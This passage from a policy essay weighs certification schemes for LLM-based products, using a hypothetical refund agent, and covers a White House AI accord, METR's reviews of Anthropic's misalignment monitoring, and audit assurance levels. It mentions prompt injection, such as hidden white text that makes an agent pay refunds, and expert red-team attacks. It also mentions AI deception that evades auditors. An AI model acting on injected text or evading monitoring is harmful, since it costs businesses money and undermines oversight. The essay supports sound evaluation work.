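The lenient pass marks are a bigger problem than statistical uncertainty. A service can pass while answering 5% of the questions it should refuse. If each forbidden question has an independent 5% chance of being answered, a user who asks 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The refund agent's vendor would go out of business at such rates. If 10% of its answers to 100,000 emails a month were unacceptable, 10,000 customers would have a complaint. However, Chinese regulators were probably not thinking of that use, and deliberately difficult test questions should produce more failures than ordinary emails.

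The larger difficulty is that the provider compiles the bank. If engineers adjust the service until it handles those 2,000 questions and then sample 1,000 of them, the score measures how well the service performs on questions it was tuned for. It would help if an outside laboratory kept its own secret bank, as the retest rule for the refund agent requires. Providers may hire an outside body to do the assessment or do it themselves, although the local authorities may run checks before they register a service.

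The 31 risks mostly concern what a service writes, and they don't include prompt injection. A customer-service agent could pass every test in the table and still pay $100 to anybody who asks in white text. A company that builds its application on somebody else's registered model also faces a lighter procedure, normally registration with the local authorities. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so it would fall into this group.

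Still, the Chinese standard defines a pass clearly enough that anyone can calculate how much it shows and argue that the 95% requirement should be 99%. Neither AIUC-1 nor the AI Act attempts this.

### The White House accord: an auditor with no instructions

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the xAI models. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

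1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed.

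The third layer is the independent assessment, and the accord contains little more about it than that one sentence. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman would gain from a rule that reserved the work for accredited firms, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

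The accord resembles SOC 2 in that the company designs its own controls, then hires and pays somebody to judge them. But a SOC 2 auditor must have a licence, work to published criteria and undergo peer review, and none of these requirements applies by default to an auditor under the accord.

Nothing forces the companies to comply either. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino, and Trump called it morally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures might later become law.

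Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies have since agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

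Oddly, each company chooses its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check. A careful auditor could use that month to press for stricter standards, but the company could also use it to find an auditor who would accept whatever it planned to write.

The accord applies to companies that make models, so it would not cover the refund agent or its vendor. At most, the vendor could ask its model supplier for the auditor's findings, which the accord does not require the supplier to publish. The federal government has also been developing a framework for reviewing AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not released the framework, and it was unclear which models it covers. A buyer can learn almost nothing from an approval under unpublished rules, because outsiders cannot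 know what requirements the model met.

### The schemes side by side

In each of these schemes the company under examination bears the cost, whether it hires an examiner or does the work itself.

| Scheme | What somebody examines | Who examines it | Pass mark | How long it lasts | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The agent under simulated attack; its code; the vendor's policies | AIUC tests; an authorised firm such as Schellman audits | Pass or fail, with no single maximum failure rate for all products | One year, with tests at least every three months | The certificate, and a report of about 100 pages from the vendor |
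| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The same, plus the company's controls over several months | As above, plus an accounting firm | As above, plus the accountant's opinion | The opinion covers a past period; the tests recur quarterly | Both reports, on the vendor's terms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI | An accredited certification body | The company meets the standard's requirements; no failure rate | Three years, with yearly checks | The certificate and its scope |
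| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system and its technical documents | Usually the provider itself | An "appropriate" level | Until a substantial modification | The declaration, the accuracy figures in the instructions, and usually an entry in an EU database |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data and answers to test questions | The provider or its contractor; the authorities decide on registration | 90% acceptable answers; 95% refusals of forbidden questions | Until a major update, which calls for a new assessment | The service's name on an official list |
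| White House accord | The company's controls over its most advanced models | An outside auditor that the company chooses | None | No fixed term | Nothing that the accord requires; the findings go to a board committee |

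## What would a credible certification scheme for LLM-based products require?

Each existing scheme has something the retailer needs, but none has all three of the necessary features. AIUC-1's testers attack the agent, China's standard sets numerical failure rates, and the European version of Common Criteria has rules for withdrawing a certificate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for filling such gaps. It calls for independent auditors to examine the companies that develop the most advanced models. The refund agent's vendor only rents such a model, but many of the paper's ideas carry over.

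### The claim and the boundary

Windows 2000 earned its EAL4 certificate against a protection profile that assumed users were not hostile. A certificate for the refund agent therefore has to specify the attacker it covers, for example anyone who can open customer accounts, place 50 orders, send unlimited emails and rent the same model to practise attacks on.

The certified claim also has to name a harm. Few vendors would risk claiming that a product "resists prompt injection", but a laboratory can check the claim that "whatever the model outputs, this attacker cannot take more than $5,000". Brundage and colleagues similarly ask companies for "verifiable, scoped claims".

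Patel thinks the only question that matters when a vendor draws the boundary is whether the vendor can produce evidence for everything inside it. That would leave a rented model outside, but the model is what worries the retailer. The scheme can get around this by putting the model's effects (the refunds, order lookups and messages) inside the boundary. The evaluator would then count every bad refund against the product, whatever caused it.

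The model company's own test results cannot fill the gap. Patel describes vendors who present an encryption algorithm certificate that covers the library but not the key size in use, or that predates the latest patch. A model's test results have the same problem if they cover a different version of the model, or filters that the vendor has switched off.

### The evidence

A certification scheme needs to evaluate the refund agent in two parts, as FIPS 140 does for random number generators, with exhaustive tests or proofs for the refund code and statistical tests for the model. The certificate should report the two kinds of result separately, because only the refund limit enforced in code holds against an adaptive attacker.

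The vendor must not have seen the test emails, a safeguard the Chinese standard lacks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant canary data, distinctive strings that would later reveal whether somebody had trained a model on the tests.

This kind of promise is hard to police for the refund agent, because every test email passes through the vendor's servers and then the model company's. Retiring each email after one use is safer. New versions of ordinary emails are easy to write, but new attacks take experts time to write.

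The evaluator should also file the test plan before testing starts, a practice scientists call pre-registration. The plan should state the number of emails, what counts as a failure, and the pass mark. If the certifier publishes every plan, a vendor can no longer fail at several laboratories and show buyers only the run that passed.

For attacks by experts, the report should state the experts' skill and the hours they spent, since Common Criteria scores a ten-minute attack the same as a seven-hour one. The scheme could offer bands of 10, 100 and 1,000 expert hours, which would cost $2,000, $20,000 and $200,000 at $200 an hour. An agent that pays refunds of up to $100 might need the middle band, and one that pays supplier invoices of $50,000 might need the highest.

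### After the certificate is issued

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and the scheme downgrades the certificate when a condition changes. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new examination. The retest rule for the refund agent is one possible answer.

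Schemes such as TRUSTe and Common Criteria have rarely punished anyone, so some penalties should be automatic. For example, if the refund code issued a refund outside its limits, the vendor would have 72 hours to report it, and the certificate would be suspended until a fix passed the tests.

Vendors have a reason not to report problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and even bounties. An employee who knows that a penetration test never took place is better placed to reveal it than an outside reviewer.

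Incident reports also help the owners of other products. If each certificate listed the product's model, filter and libraries, the certifier could search for every product that shared a broken part. Finding the products affected by the ROCA vulnerability took expert judgement.

Finally, the public report should show where testing was limited, which Common Criteria certificates do not do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list what they left out and why, including any access the company refused. If the company had no good reason to refuse, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

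### What private evidence changed for METR

METR, a non-profit that evaluates how capable and dangerous AI models are, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. These reviews show how much an evaluator's view can depend on evidence that the public never sees.

In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A scheme that can only pass or fail a product could not record that an assessor accepted the developer's conclusion but not its evidence.

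Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training.

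The private evidence didn't change the rating, but it changed the reason for it, which affects how long the rating will last. Good monitoring might still work on next year's model, but that model will be more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company computers, desks and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

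The results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that disclosure could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

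Certifiers could copy that table. The retailer does not need to read the wording of successful attacks on the refund agent, and publishing it would help thieves. But the retailer should learn that the laboratory withheld, say, twelve successful attacks, all of which used attachments.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

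METR does lack authority, since it can publish a criticism but cannot stop a release, and it needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access. But in its reviews METR criticised the company's survey, monitoring and handling of the warning threshold, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic.

### AI Assurance Levels

An outsider reading these reviews needs to know how much METR could examine in each one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs are their rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

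| Level | What the auditor gets | What can still escape | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly through its ordinary interface, plus some documents | Anything the company conceals; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, logs and records; staff interviews; reruns of some company tests | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sustained concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
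| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent checks by several teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Like the EALs of Common Criteria, the AALs grade only the depth of the examination, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

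EALs and AALs differ in whom the evaluator distrusts. At a higher EAL, the product must generally withstand a stronger outside attacker, while the laboratory treats the vendor as fallible but basically honest. At a higher AAL, the auditor relies less on the company's word. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to catch a company that is secretly training another model. After the Delve allegations, buyers of product certificates might also want evaluators to rely somewhat less on the vendor's word.

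Brundage and colleagues apply their levels to a whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which a finding is true of one part but misleading about the rest. The Next Web describes an example from Anthropic's August report. The company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, although Anthropic had deployed models with those safeguards in May 2025. An auditor who tested only the protected service would have found working filters.

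The problem is smaller for a product. The refund agent can do harm only through its tools and messages, which an evaluator can list, whereas a developer's most dangerous model may be unreleased. But the vendor might sell the agent to 30 retailers, each with its own prompt and refund limit, and a certificate for one setup would be weak evidence about the other 29, so the certificate should state which settings it covers.

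Evaluators have a harder time getting access, because the vendor cannot show them the internals of a model it rents. The price of an audit also matters more. If the vendor's annual margin is $20,000 per customer, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would use up a year's margin from 15 customers.

The levels are still a rough outline. Nobody has shown that two audit teams working at the same level would reach the same conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether they do.

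### Who chooses the evaluator

The alternatives to letting a company pick and pay its own examiner all have costs.

A certification scheme could assign each vendor a laboratory at random instead of letting the vendor choose. If two of ten laboratories are lenient, a vendor that can choose will go to one of them, but a randomly assigned vendor has only a 20% chance of getting one. A laboratory would also gain no business from a reputation for leniency.

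Economists tested random assignment of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the rechecking may have mattered as much as the random assignment.

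Assignment works only if most laboratories can do the job, but few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ a few hundred people full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Someone also has to set the fee, and a low fee would reward laboratories for rushing.

Government review causes delays, as the FIPS 140 queue shows. An official could not review 43 changes a year to every agent, but could sample evaluations and have another laboratory repeat part of each.

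Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be overseen by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's credentials. A government that licenses a laboratory may be reluctant to disown it, as Britain was over the tachographs. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

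Insurers could choose and pay the evaluator, since they cover losses when an evaluation misses a flaw. But wrong refusals would rarely lead to claims, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms from coverage. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, two of whom work for AIUC, which has an interest in such insurance. The paper recommends no payment model for now, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

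### People, processes or products

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favours certifying AI assurance professionals first, through a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. Certifying their processes would require settled standards, which do not exist yet. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, although independent assessors are a fairly small part of it.

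This order makes sense for work that depends on judgement. The evaluator's skill matters a great deal because no published procedure can guarantee that they will think of a new way to fool the refund agent. But a professional title does not ensure that its holder did the work. If DeepDelver is right, the firms that signed the Delve reports were licensed, or at least presented themselves as licensed.

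A scheme could certify the product's refund code now, without waiting for a profession of evaluators to form, because a script that requests $100.01 gets the same result whoever runs it.

### A certificate for the refund agent

Such a certificate might contain the following, with invented results. Before testing, the laboratory filed its pass marks with the certifier: an upper bound of 1% for wrong refusals, and 0.5% for wrong payments, false statements and known attacks.

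| Entry | Text of the certificate | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Refund agent 4.2 at one retailer, with the exact model version, tools and filters, and a checksum of the system prompt; refund limit $100 | How the agent behaves at other retailers; whether the model company has altered its servers |
| Attacker | Anyone who can open customer accounts, place up to 50 orders, send unlimited emails and rent the same model for practice | Thieves with a staff password; dishonest employees of the vendor |
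| Refund code | Whatever the model outputs, the code pays one refund per order at most, never above the order's price or $100, and only to the original payment method. Staff must approve anything beyond $6,000 a day. All 4,000 scripted tests gave the required result | Theft within the limits, which could reach $5,000 |
| Customer data | The code looks up only the logged-in customer's orders. All 600 attempts to reach others failed | Personal details that customers put in their own emails |
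| Ordinary refund requests | 5,000 unseen requests, each marked by two people: 15 wrongly paid (upper bound 0.46%) and 25 wrongly refused (0.70%) | Whether the returns policy is fair; requests unlike the retailer's past mail |
| Other replies | 5,000 unseen emails: six replies contained a false date, price or promise (upper bound 0.24%) | Rudeness; errors that both markers missed |
| Known attacks | 300 templates in ten wordings each: no refund that was not owed (upper bound 0.28%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 within a template) | Attacks that nobody has written yet |
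| New attacks | Three experts, 100 hours in total: two attacks worked, the first after 22 hours. Neither broke the limits in the refund code | What better or more patient attackers would find; the wording, which the laboratory withheld |
| Thin testing | 40 emails with attachments, all handled correctly (upper bound 7.2%); nothing in any language except English | How the agent treats most attachments and all foreign-language mail |
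| Evaluator | Assigned by the scheme for a fixed fee; a second laboratory reran 500 tests | Whether a different team of experts would have done better |
| Validity | Twelve months, or until a change that requires a full retest; suspension if the code ever pays outside its limits | New attack methods that appear during the year; incidents that nobody notices |

By these figures, if 3,000 of the month's emails ask for refunds averaging $38, the agent might wrongly pay up to 14 of them, at a cost of about $530, and wrongly refuse up to 21. Up to about 240 of 100,000 replies might contain a false statement. The daily cap of $6,000 exceeds the $3,800 a day that the retailer would pay if it granted every request.

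The result for new attacks is less reassuring. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, two in 100 hours are consistent with one every 16 hours or so. At $200 an hour, a thief would spend about $3,200 to take up to $5,000, and could share the wording of the attack with others. The retailer might then lower the limit to $50 a refund, which would halve the most the thief could take. A certificate with only the word "passed" would not have given the retailer a reason to do so.

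### The case against certifying now

Some critics would say that certifying LLM-based products is premature. Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most advanced AI. They also warn that standards take years to revise while AI changes within months, and that companies will aim at whatever the standard measures. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. On this view, a certificate would give buyers confidence that the science cannot support.

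That is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, and against certifying a medical chatbot whose harm comes entirely through text. It is a weak argument against certifying the refund limits, which rest on methods older than LLMs. Waiting would not keep certificates off the market either, because vendors can already buy AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Certificates could still create false confidence, since some of the large customers of DeepDelver's company never opened its SOC 2 report and would probably not read a column headed "What it leaves unsaid".

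Liability might do more than certification. A vendor that had to repay every fraudulent refund would have a reason to fix the agent without a laboratory telling it what to test, and the retailer could require repayment in the contract. But liability works only after the loss, and a vendor with four customers and an $80,000 annual margin could not repay a $300,000 theft. The two approaches work well together, because the certificate's limits and logs would help a court or an insurer decide whether the vendor had kept its promise.

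Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, involve far more people than hiring three experts. The refund limits make bounties affordable, since a $5,000 bounty would pay as much as exploiting the flaw, without the risk of prison. But if nobody claims the bounty in a year, the retailer cannot tell whether skilled people tried for 1,000 hours or nobody tried at all.

Public benchmarks are cheaper still, and anyone can compare the results. For example, FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking each model would help the vendor choose a model. But public benchmarks cannot cover the vendor's prompt, tools or refund code, and developers can train on the tests.

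The cost to small vendors is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups unable to manage even a light audit might not launch their products. If the refund agent needs 300 hours of laboratory work on the code and the report at $200 an hour, the 100 expert hours, and 667 hours of marking at $40 an hour, its first evaluation would cost about $107,000. The year's retests would add $81,500, bringing the total to about $188,000, which is more than the annual margin from nine customers.

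Vendors could share part of that cost by using the same certified refund code, just as many products contain the same validated encryption module. If 50 vendors used one certified payment module, its $60,000 evaluation would cost each of them $1,200. Each vendor would still need to test how the module works within its own product.

For other products, the scheme could let vendors with low loss limits publish a supplier's declaration, which would report the same test results without involving a laboratory. An agent that could lose at most $500 a day might qualify, and its vendor would need a full certificate only when a retailer wanted a higher limit.
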